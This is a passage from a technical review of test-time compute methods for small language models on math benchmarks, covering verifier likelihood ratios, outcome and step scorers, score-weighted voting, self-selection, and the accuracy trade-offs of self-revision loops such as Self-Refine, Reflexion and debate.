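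The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds that a sample is correct are 1 to 19. An acceptance multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, the acceptance rate for correct samples divided by the rate for wrong ones. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds become 9 to 19. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, the ratio would have to be 171, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct samples could accept only about 0.5% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, a ratio of 9 is enough to make 90% of accepted answers right.

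Because of this difference between problems, retrying can lower the accuracy of the accepted answers. A model might have a 50% success rate on half of a benchmark's problems and 5% on the rest. After one sample per problem, 77% of the accepted answers are right, because most of them belong to the easier half. After unlimited retries, every problem has an accepted answer, but only 61% are right. Retrying still raises the share of all problems with a correct answer from 25% to 61%, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is no worse than none. For programming tasks with unit tests as the verifier, Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free.

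Checking each answer a second time would help if the errors in the two verdicts were independent. The ratio would then be 9 × 9 = 81, and 81% of the answers accepted twice would be right. In practice, a verifier that misses a flaw once may well miss it again. Another remedy is to choose the most common accepted answer. In the example with 1,000 samples, the correct answer, accepted 45 times, wins if no wrong answer appears 45 or more times among the other 95 accepted.

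### Scoring finished answers

Best-of-N can rank its samples with an outcome scorer, a model that reads a problem and a complete solution and returns one number, usually an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained their scorer on sampled solutions labelled right or wrong by the final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct.

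Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters by comparing solutions to the same problem. For each pair of a correct solution i and a wrong solution j, the main part of the training loss is

−log σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where r is the score. The loss is small when the correct solution scores well above the wrong one, so training pushes the two scores apart.

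A scorer processes all the tokens of a solution in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one after another. To solve AIME problems, Montgomery and colleagues drew 32 samples from a 32-billion-parameter model, and scoring them took about 2% as many operations as generating them. On one H100 graphics processor, scoring took 1.7 seconds and generation took 1,434. But the scorer was about a twentieth of the generator's size and processed only the final write-ups, not the long reasoning before them. Processing a token takes roughly as many operations per parameter as generating one, so pairing a small generator with a scorer of equal size that processes whole solutions would about double the operations.

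Best-of-N can become less accurate with too many candidates. In 2021 experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem and then fell. They suggested that a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Because best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, a single wrong solution that outscores the correct ones makes the final answer wrong.

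Newer scorers still have this weakness. On AIME 2025, Montgomery and colleagues' generator scored 51.9% with one sample and 66.6% with a vote over 32, while best-of-32 reached only 60.8%. When they repeated the test on AIME problems with generators of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, best-of-N was slightly worse than voting with few samples and far worse with many.

### Scoring each step

A step scorer, or process reward model, scores every step of a solution. The same model can also serve as an outcome scorer, as one fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B does in the blog post *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp*. To score the outcome, the software gives the model the whole solution and records the probability that its reply is a plus sign. To score steps, the software feeds in one step at a time and records that probability after each.

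Best-of-N needs a single number per solution, so it has to combine the step scores. If a solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.15, the minimum is 0.2 and the mean is 0.74. The mean stays high despite the low-scoring step, even though a single error usually ruins a math solution. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods with 25 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the combined scores to weight a vote among the answers. Accuracy on MATH was 80.5% with the product, 80.1% with the minimum and 77.5% with the mean.

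Step scores can also guide a solution while the model is still writing it. Beam search generates several candidates for the next step, keeps the partial solutions with the best scores and continues from those. But a correct step may not be useful. In one example from Fadeeva and colleagues, each term of a sequence is twice the previous one plus 1, and solving the problem requires an argument about prime numbers. Beam search kept computing the next term. Those steps were correct and scored 1.000, but by the 21st term the search had not started on the argument.

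Their remedy is a second scorer that estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. Their method accepts a candidate step with a probability that depends on both scores, instead of always keeping the best one. It then takes a vote over five solutions built this way.

### Weighting votes by score

The more dependable use of a scorer is to combine it with the vote. Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all samples that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total:

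â = argmax_a Σ r(s_i), summed over the samples s_i that end in a

Suppose three samples for the bakery problem end in 13, with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, and a fourth ends in 12 with a score of 0.9. Best-of-four returns 12, while the weighted vote returns 13, which has a total score of 1.8. Weighting can also overturn a majority. If two samples end in 12 with scores of 0.2 and 0.3, and a third ends in 13 with a score of 0.9, the weighted vote returns 13.

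Montgomery and colleagues' scorer made results worse in best-of-32 but improved them when used to weight votes. The weighted vote scored 68.8% on AIME 2025, against 66.6% for the plain vote, and 85.6% against 83.4% on AIME 2024. They also tried taking the average score for each answer and subtracting a penalty of 0.5 · ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of samples that gave the answer. With N = 32, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.11 for one that appears 15 times. This did about as well as the weighted vote. Both methods beat plain voting at every generator size from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

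Those gains required little extra computation because the scorer was much smaller than the generator. Fadeeva and colleagues tested the opposite case, a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter step scorer, and counted the scorer's computation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Token and TFLOP counts are per MATH problem, and a TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations. OlympiadBench consists of olympiad-level problems.

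| Method | Generated tokens | TFLOPs | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 587 | 2.1 | 70.6 | 33.6 |
| Plain vote, 5 samples | 2,928 | 9.1 | 75.2 | 35.4 |
| Plain vote, 25 samples | 14,778 | 44.6 | 76.5 | 38.7 |
| Weighted vote, 5 samples | 2,964 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 38.6 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 14,791 | 253.1 | 80.5 | 43.6 |
| Beam search on step scores | 19,837 | 338.9 | 77.4 | 38.5 |
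| Random acceptance with two scorers | 13,839 | 264.8 | 81.2 | 44.4 |

A weighted vote over five samples generates a fifth as many tokens as a plain vote over 25, but it takes 17% more operations because scoring the samples takes 4.7 times as much computation as generating them. That is about the ratio of the scoring model's size to the generating model's. With nearly equal computation, the weighted vote is 1.5 points more accurate on MATH, and the two are level on OlympiadBench.

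The case for the scorer is stronger when more computation is available. On MATH, going from five samples to 25 added only 1.3 points to the plain vote, while the weighted vote with 25 samples scored four points higher than the plain vote with 25. The weighted vote also took more than five times as much computation, enough for a plain vote over roughly 140 samples, which Fadeeva and colleagues did not run. Since the plain vote was already levelling off on MATH, the larger vote probably wouldn't have closed the gap there. On OlympiadBench the plain vote was still improving, so it is less clear which method would do better.

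Steering the generation added less than a point over the weighted vote on either benchmark and used slightly more compute. Beam search on step scores was less accurate and used more compute. In a smaller test on OlympiadBench, its accuracy began to fall once the search widened to about five solutions with five candidates per step, though it held up better on MATH. The step scorer was trained on data from MATH problems, so its scores are probably more reliable there, and it may help less on other problems.

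### Verifiers that write out their checks

A language model can also check a solution by working through it in writing before giving a verdict. The software can ask for several such checks and average the verdicts. However, each check requires generating new text, which is often longer than the solution.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included this cost in a comparison with voting. If S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution and λ the length of a check relative to a solution, the total cost in units of one solution is

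C = S(1 + λV)

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to verify its own solutions, using checks written by GPT-4o as training data, and allowed checks twice as long as solutions (λ = 2). With 32 checks per solution, this verifier matched a vote on MATH problems with a quarter as many solutions. But generating and checking each solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times the compute of generating it alone, so the verifier needs about 16 times as much compute as the vote in total.

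Even when the number of checks was chosen more economically, the verifier needed eight times the computation to match voting. It needed 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, a gain of 5.4 points took 512 times as much. The benefit was greatest on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, the Llama verifier almost doubled voting's score, using 256 times the computation. Llama without the fine-tuning needed up to 16 times as much computation as the fine-tuned version to reach the same accuracy.

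Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a large compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. A budget ten times larger therefore calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

Gupta and colleagues tested a more elaborate system in which models rewrite a solution as a chain of justified steps, check every step, and decline to answer if a step fails. With Qwen3-14B as solver and judge, it generated about 45,000 tokens per problem, as many as eight or nine ordinary answers. On 100 MATH-500 problems, accuracy among the answered problems was 0.2 to 4.8 points above the solver's overall accuracy, depending on the models used, but the system left 13 to 27% of the problems unanswered. The researchers compared the system with voting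 at equal compute only on multiple-choice science questions, where it answered 35% of the questions and got 87.6% of those right. Eight-sample voting got 82.9% right on the 35% of questions with the strongest agreement. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to +18.5 points, too wide to say which is better. In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems failed while the system was still rewriting the solution, before a judge had checked any steps.

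### A model judging its own samples

The easiest selector to set up is the model that wrote the samples, since this requires no second model and no training. The user puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to pick the best. Mirzaei compared this with voting on the same eight samples, so only the final choice differed. In the table, an override is a question on which the model's pick differed from the most common answer. The last column covers overrides where exactly one of the two answers was correct. Mirzaei reports these as percentages, and the counts are calculated from those percentages and the accuracies.

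| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Counting | Difference (95% interval) | Overrides in 150 questions | Model right, counting wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) | 30 | 2 of 16 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) | 55 | 2 of 21 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) | 17 | 3 of 14 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) | 48 | 1 of 28 |
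| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) | 8 | 1 of 5 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) | 24 | 2 of 6 |

Letting the model pick an answer was clearly worse than taking the most common one at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the differences are too small to distinguish from zero. The gap closed because the 7B model overrode the most common answer far less often than the smaller models. When it did override, it was still wrong more often than right, though its true success rate is very uncertain because only 11 of its overrides were informative.

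The smallest model, at 1.5B parameters, hardly seems to have compared the solutions. It chose the first one in the prompt about three quarters of the time. Always choosing the first of eight random samples is the same as drawing one sample, and the model's results are close to its single-sample accuracy of 70.1% on GSM8K and 44.1% on MATH-500.

Judging also requires the model to read eight solutions again, which a count of generated tokens alone leaves out. When Mirzaei counted input tokens as well and compared the method with a vote given the same total budget, the 3B model's deficit on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. But on the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method gave the 7B model a readable answer, the model's own pick beat a vote with the same budget by 2.7 points. Those questions were generally shorter and easier, so this is weak evidence for self-judging, though a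 7B model may gain a little from it.

A more careful prompt may not solve the problem. Agrawal and colleagues had models of 4 to 12 billion parameters check their own four samples by quoting the facts each solution relied on and marking whether it used them correctly. This lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 2.3 points on MATH-500 compared with voting. In one problem, a girl was promised $4 for each mowing after the first four. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that calculated her pay for every mowing.

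They also calculated how reliable a verdict must be to overrule a vote. In their GSM8K data, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. These are odds of 3.5 and 0.107, so preferring the lone answer requires a likelihood ratio of more than 32. When the votes split 2–1–1, preferring a one-vote answer requires a ratio of nearly 10. The models' approval of their own solutions had a ratio of only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, too low to overrule anything except a tie. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same weakness across 37 models from seven families. Self-verification gained little on any task, and stronger models were better at checking the answers of other families than their own.

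### Borrowing a stronger checker

Agrawal and colleagues then gave the same samples to gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 117 billion parameters. With the fact-quoting prompt, it was 47.5 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one on GSM8K, and 11.8 times as likely on MATH-500. It did better still when it could reason freely and name the best answer, scoring 94.1% on the GSM8K problems and 66.0% on the MATH-500 problems, which closed most of the gap between the vote and coverage.

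Half of the problems were altered versions, which the researchers kept only if gpt-oss-120b could solve them. This favours gpt-oss-120b as a checker. On the unaltered problems, the gains over voting were 4.5 and 9.8 points. The extra call happened only when the four samples disagreed, and it added 21% to the tokens on GSM8K and 49% on MATH-500.

A checker weaker than the generator can lower accuracy. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, replaced one of seven votes with a verifier's verdict on hard MATH-500 problems. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose by 24.2 points on questions where a single vote decided the outcome. When the roles were reversed, it fell by 11.2 points. Neither model is small and open, and Shu's procedure marks each vote as right or wrong, which requires the answer key. In an ordinary vote over answers,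 the loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Agrawal and colleagues left out two comparisons that matter to anyone considering their set-up. First, they did not spend the checker's tokens on a larger vote. A few more samples would probably not have matched the checker, since the fourth had added only 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH-500. Second, they did not have the checker, gpt-oss-120b, answer the unaltered problems itself. It uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so its operations per token are comparable to those of the small models, but all 117 billion have to be stored. A user with the memory to run it could give it the problem directly, and if its own answers are better than its selections, the small model's samples add nothing.

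## Asking the model to revise or retry its answer

Voting and scoring leave each sample as the model wrote it. Revision lets the model fix a single bad step and keep the good parts of a draft, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### How the loops run

Mirzaei implemented three revision methods for the Qwen2.5 experiments, and none of the prompts contained the correct answer.

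In Self-Refine, the model writes a solution, points out errors in it, and then rewrites it using that critique, with a separate call for each step. Each later round critiques and rewrites the latest solution. Mirzaei stopped after three rounds, or seven calls, and graded the last solution.

After each solution, Reflexion prompts the model to label its own answer correct or incorrect. The loop ends if the model labels the answer correct. Otherwise, the model writes a short note on what might have gone wrong and solves the problem again with its notes in the prompt. Mirzaei allowed three such retries, so a problem could take up to ten calls.

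In debate, three copies of the model first solve the problem separately. Each copy then receives the other two solutions and writes an updated one. After two rounds of updates, a majority vote over the three final answers determines the result. This takes nine calls to the model, and the number of rounds is fixed in advance.

When a program fails with an error, the model receives the problem, the failed program and the error message, and writes a new program. It retries until a program runs or the attempts run out. A program that runs but gives a wrong answer, like the one that printed 12 for the bakery problem, also ends the retries because it produces no error message.

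Suppose a model's programs give the right answer on 60% of problems, crash on 10%, and run but give a wrong answer on 30%. Retrying only after crashes can't raise accuracy above 70%. If the new programs are right two times in three, as often as the ones that ran the first time, accuracy ends at about 67%. This loop can't spoil a right answer, because it leaves programs that ran unchanged. *THOR* (2025) builds this kind of feedback into math models, which use the results of running code to correct faulty reasoning steps.

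### Repaired and spoiled answers

A round of revision changes accuracy in two ways. It repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let r be the share of wrong answers that a round repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. If accuracy is a before the round, it is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

afterwards. Take a model that starts at 60% with r = 0.10. One round repairs a tenth of the 40% that are wrong, which adds 4 points. If h = 0.05, the round also spoils 3 points' worth of right answers, and accuracy rises to 61%. If h = 0.08, it spoils 4.8 points' worth, and accuracy falls to 59.2%.

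Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance, so that (1 − a)r = ah. Solving for a gives the limit

a* = r / (r + h)

With r = 0.10, the limit is 66.7% for h = 0.05 and 55.6% for h = 0.08. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − r − h, so after t rounds

a_t = a* + (1 − r − h)^t · (a_0 − a*)

After five rounds, the first model has reached 63.7% and the second has dropped to 57.2%. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that starts above its limit loses accuracy by revising.

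Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and tested it on eight models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated the two rates from one round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. Their revision prompt only repeated the question. For Llama 3 8B, the predictions were close and the rates hardly changed between rounds. Accuracy also approached the same level whether the researchers set the starting accuracy to 0%, 100% or a value in between.

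Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same two rates to work out when a round pays off. Repairs outnumber losses only if

r > h · a / (1 − a)

The factor a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before revision, is 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a round of revision that makes more than 1 in 19 right answers wrong lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one. Revision is therefore most likely to help on problems that the model mostly gets wrong.

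Reitich applies this accounting to results that Jie Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4, a much larger model. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right at first, and 183 after one round of self-correction. The round could have repaired at most the nine wrong answers, so it spoiled between eight and 17 right ones. In another run, the researchers used the answer key to leave right answers alone, which a user who doesn't know the answers can't do. The score rose to 195. No right answers could be spoiled, so h was zero and the gain came from four repairs.

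The rates also depend on what goes into the prompt. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with a worked solution by Mistral in the prompt. The second pass corrected 32 of the 81 wrong answers but made 114 of the 419 right ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Accuracy would have fallen even if the second pass had corrected all 81 wrong answers, because it made more than 81 right answers wrong.

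With the roles reversed, Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. That is only 1.4 points above Llama's own score, so using Llama alone would have been nearly as accurate.

The rates also depend on problem difficulty. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting. When Llama helped Mistral, one pair of rates for all levels predicted accuracy on new problems to within about 0.8 points if the mix of levels stayed the same, but the average error was 7.1 points if every problem came from a single level. Rates measured on GSM8K are therefore a poor guide to how revision would affect accuracy on the AIME.

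Some prompts are designed to keep h low. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses one that instructs the model to keep its original logic if the critique found no errors. This instruction can help only as far as the critique is reliable. To test h alone, Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests. The revisions broke 28 of them (7.8%), and 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. If a model has 60% accuracy and a round of revision spoils 7.8% of its right answers, the round has to repair nearly 12% of the wrong ones to break even.

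### Revision against voting with the same number of tokens

A revision method may raise accuracy but still do so less than voting would with the same number of tokens. Mirzaei compared each method with voting at equal token counts, including the tokens spent on critiques and notes. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine used about as many tokens as five independent samples, and three rounds of Reflexion used as many tokens as six or seven samples.

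The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of the equal-compute vote, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. "Forced Reflexion" is Mirzaei's variant, which skips the model's verdict and always runs three rounds of notes and retries. Mirzaei did not run standard Reflexion or debate at 7B.

| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Standard Reflexion | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
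| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.2) | −5.0 (−11.1 to +1.1) | +3.9 (−1.2 to +8.9) | −5.2 (−10.0 to −0.7) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.8 to −0.8) | −9.0 (−15.3 to −2.7) | +1.7 (−3.2 to +6.8) | −5.6 (−11.5 to +0.2) |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 (−8.5 to −1.3) | −5.3 (−9.6 to −1.3) | −1.4 (−5.0 to +2.0) | −2.3 (−6.5 to +1.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 (−10.5 to +0.1) | −4.2 (−10.3 to +1.8) | −1.5 (−7.0 to +4.1) | −2.4 (−7.7 to +2.7) |
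| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 (−6.9 to −0.9) | −5.5 (−10.2 to −1.2) | – | – |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 (−11.1 to −2.0) | −10.1 (−15.0 to −5.7) | – | – |

Self-Refine and forced Reflexion were less accurate than voting in all 12 comparisons. This gap did not fade at 7B parameters, unlike the loss in accuracy from letting a model pick among its own samples.

The study made 36 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold nearly two of them would be expected to look significant by chance. Mirzaei therefore applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each result as the number of comparisons grows. When the correction was applied separately within each combination of model and benchmark, seven of the 12 deficits remained significant, including all four at 7B. When it was applied across all 36 comparisons, only the 10.1 points that forced Reflexion lost at 7B on MATH-500 remained significant.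 The shared direction of the results is stronger evidence than the individual results. If revision and voting were equally good, both revision methods would be unlikely to trail voting in all six combinations, though the shared questions and samples make the exact probability hard to calculate.

Self-Refine seems to have had little effect on accuracy. It ran at temperature zero, so its first draft should match the greedy answer. In five of the six cases, its accuracy after three rounds was the same as greedy decoding's, including 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH-500 at 7B. In the sixth, it got four fewer of the 150 questions right. Either the rewrites rarely changed whether an answer was right, or they fixed about as many answers as they broke. The gap in the table comes almost entirely from the accuracy that voting would have gained with the same number of tokens.

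Forced Reflexion did somewhat worse than greedy decoding in five cases and tied in one. The largest drops were 4.0 points at 1.5B and 3.3 at 7B, both on MATH-500. Its prompt tells the model that the answer may be wrong and asks what went wrong, even when the answer is right. That probably raises h. On GSM8K, the 7B model could lose any of 133 right answers but could fix at most 17 wrong ones.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per call explains part of the gap on MATH-500, because it hurts single-answer methods more than a vote. For the 7B model, Mirzaei repeated the analysis on the 109 questions for which every method gave a readable answer. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while forced Reflexion's deficit remained significant. Those questions are easier than average, so this analysis doesn't cleanly correct for the limit. The limit did not contribute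 to the deficits on GSM8K.

Mirzaei tried only one wording of each prompt, and a better one might improve the revision results by raising r or lowering h. However, the comparison counted only generated tokens, and revision methods also take earlier drafts and critiques as input. Counting those input tokens would put them further behind.

### When the model decides whether to retry

Standard Reflexion never retried an answer at 1.5B, although it looks better than the other methods in the table and, at that size, appears to beat the vote. The 1.5B model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so the method was greedy decoding with a short verdict added. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MATH-500, against 72.0% and 47.3% for greedy decoding. Those differences are three questions and two, and reflection can't have caused them because no retry took place.

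A model that approves every answer has r = 0 and h = 0. The 3B model, by contrast, retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions, but it got only one more question right than greedy decoding on each benchmark. On MATH-500, it used nearly five times as many tokens as greedy decoding.

Debate gained more, scoring 2.0 to 3.3 points above greedy decoding. It still scored below a vote using equal compute, but the deficits are no longer significant after correction. Mirzaei suggests that debate did comparatively well because it ends with a vote. There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from the discussion itself. Mirzaei reports that Choi and colleagues (2025) showed that when all copies update at the same time, the expected value of their average belief in the correct answer doesn't change from one round to the next. Rounds of debate then make the copies agree more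 without making them right more often, and most of the benefit comes from the vote.

### Evidence that repeated revision helps

Some studies report large gains from revision. How they count a success matters, because a model can find the right answer and lose it again. With r = 0.10 and h = 0.08, five rounds lower accuracy from 60% to 57.2%. But the share of problems with a right answer at some point, in the first draft or any revision, is

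1 − 0.4 × 0.9⁵ = 76.4%

The second figure is a kind of coverage, and h has no effect on it.

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, found the most striking gains. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 50 olympiad-level problems and asked it to rework its answer over 12 turns. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction. Averaged over five instructions, accuracy rose from 6.9% at turn 1 to 40.5% at turn 12. These figures score only the answer given at that turn. A separate figure of 92% counts a problem as solved if the answer at any turn was correct.

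In another problem from the study, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the smallest number that met a condition. It gave the correct answer, 14, from turn 3 to turn 6, then switched to 15 and kept that answer until the end.

Llama's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. It reached about 82% when asked to elaborate on each step in more detail, but 34% and 44% when asked to improve the solution or make it better, respectively, and at most 16% when told to "refine it". In the two-rate model, revision has the most room to raise accuracy when the starting accuracy is low. At a starting accuracy of 6.9%, revision breaks even if r is only 0.07 times h.

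But other features of the result are hard to explain. If the rates were fixed, each round should add less than the one before, but Javaji and colleagues found that most new solutions appeared in turns 8 to 12. This 8-billion-parameter model also finished ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 under the elaboration prompt, at 76%, which had started at 32.4%.

The grading may be part of the explanation. A Gemini model graded all 12 attempts at once using the reference solution, which Llama never saw, and it may have passed long late answers that a program comparing final answers would have failed. The experiment also didn't compare the 12 turns with a vote over separate samples containing the same total amount of text. Llama's answers grew about fourfold under the elaboration prompt, so the 12 turns together contained about 37 times as many words as the first answer, and a fair comparison would be a vote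 over about 37 samples.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) offer stronger evidence that some small models can benefit. They tested Self-Refine on AIME 2025 with models that write out long reasoning, and averaged the results of five runs. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 45.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and from 50.0% to 56.7% for the 14-billion version. It fell from 36.0% to 34.7% for Qwen3-1.7B.

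Their own method first has the model extract useful ideas from a similar solved problem. It then runs up to three rounds in which the model suggests changes to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one. The procedure relies on the model's own reviews and doesn't use the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy after each round.

| Model | Before refinement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Vote over 32 samples |
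|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3 | 42.7 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, as the two-rate model predicts. The 14B model gained 5.3 of its 6 points in that round. The smallest model's changes are too small to interpret, since two points correspond to three answers out of 150. Wang and colleagues' headline scores use each model's best round, which slightly favours the method because they could identify that round only after grading.

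The vote over 32 samples was still 0.7 to 2 points more accurate than the best round of refinement. Wang and colleagues chose this vote for the comparison because the two methods make a similar number of model calls that include the problem. They did not match the number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy. It suggests that refinement can come close to voting in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that reason at length. Mirzaei's older Qwen2.5 models did not reason at length.

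*CyberCorrect* (2026) reports that Self-Refine scored 70.3% with an average of 3.8 calls, against 67.5% for a five-sample vote and 58.4% for a single answer. Calls can differ in length, so the result doesn't show that Self-Refine would win with equal tokens. The paper also found that 22.7% of corrections in a simple retry loop made the output worse. It cut this to 8.2% by stopping when the errors no longer decreased, detecting answers that flipped back and forth, and restoring an earlier version after a bad change.

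*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures how many wrong answers revision fixes, but not how many right answers it spoils. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% of its errors, while a stronger DeepSeek model fixed 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. The proposed explanation is that weaker models make more calculation slips, which a second look can catch, while stronger models' remaining errors lie in how they set up the problem. If so, small models should be good candidates for revision, but Self-Refine left the accuracy of Mirzaei's 1.5B model unchanged on both benchmarks.

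### Training a model to correct itself

Training can try to change a model's r and h, which prompting has to take as given. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a way to do this with Qwen3-4B. A language model writes the beginning of a solution with one subtle, unflagged error. Qwen3-4B then has to solve the problem from there, with an instruction to correct any errors it notices. It earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is exactly right and −1 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

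Rewarding the model for recovering from a flawed start should raise r. But if it trains only on flawed starts, it gets no practice at leaving a correct draft unchanged, so h could rise too. *THOR* adds rewards for individual pieces of code, so that training can credit or penalise a particular step as well as the final answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also aims at step-by-step correction.

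A higher score after such training doesn't show that the model has become better at revising. Suppose a model gets 60% before training, and afterwards gets 70% with its first answer and 71% after revising it. Training has added 11 points, but only one comes from revision, and a vote over the trained model's answers might add more for the same number of tokens. Judging a self-correcting model therefore requires its first-answer accuracy, both rates, and the accuracy of a vote that uses as many tokens as revision does.

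Mirzaei cites one result in which training helped with checking answers, if not with rewriting them. Fuxiang Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model of about 7 billion parameters to verify its own answers, and it beat majority voting. Mirzaei's untrained model of that size only matched majority voting.

Many current small models already do some revision within a single answer. Wang and colleagues describe how reasoning models try out ideas, calculate and correct themselves in a long working section before they answer. Asking such a model to revise its answer adds another round of revision to the one it has already done. If each pass takes tens of thousands of tokens, as it does for Limite 1B on the AIME, the extra round can use as much compute as a complete new sample.

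## A 0.8-point gain on Llama 3.1 8B, and how to tell a gain from noise

*Token-by-Token Regeneration and Domain Biases* (Evstafev, 2025) reported that a technique for refining answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on competition problems from 63.3% to 64.1%. According to the abstract, the technique also cut execution time by 36.7%. The accuracy gain is too small to distinguish from chance with the number of problems tested, and the time saved does not shorten a user's wait.

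### Ten models writing Python

Evstafev drew 945 problems from MATH, 27 for each combination of seven subjects and five difficulty levels. Ten models had to write Python programs that print the final answer. Each model had up to ten attempts per problem and received the error message whenever a program failed, so the scores are not single-sample accuracies. On each attempt, the model had up to two minutes to write the program, and the program had up to one minute to run.

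Another model, Mistral Large, compared the printed output with the answer key and marked it from 1 to 5. Marks of 5 (an equivalent answer) and 4 (a small formatting difference or rounding error) counted as correct. GPT-4o mini scored highest, with 83.7%, and the weakest model scored 49.2%. Evstafev describes all ten models as having 7 to 8 billion parameters, but OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini. Evstafev tested the regeneration technique only on Llama 3.1 8B, where it closed about 4% of the gap to GPT-4o mini.

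Evstafev calls token-by-token regeneration "a dynamic output refinement technique" but gives no algorithm for it. Language models always generate one token at a time, so the name doesn't explain how the technique works. It could mean resampling the tokens where the model's confidence was lowest, or restarting a program from the point where it went wrong, and these would take different amounts of compute. Evstafev also doesn't report how many extra tokens the technique generated or whether the improved run had the same number of attempts as the run without it. By September 2025, Evstafev had not posted a revised version of the paper.

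The follow-up, *Token-Hungry, Yet Precise* (Evstafev, 2025), doesn't fill the gap because it didn't test the technique. Evstafev ran five models at 11 temperatures each on the 30 problems that none of the ten models had solved, for a total of 1,650 runs. The paper mentions the technique only in the title of the first paper and in a stray sentence about better results in algebra, repeated word for word from that paper.

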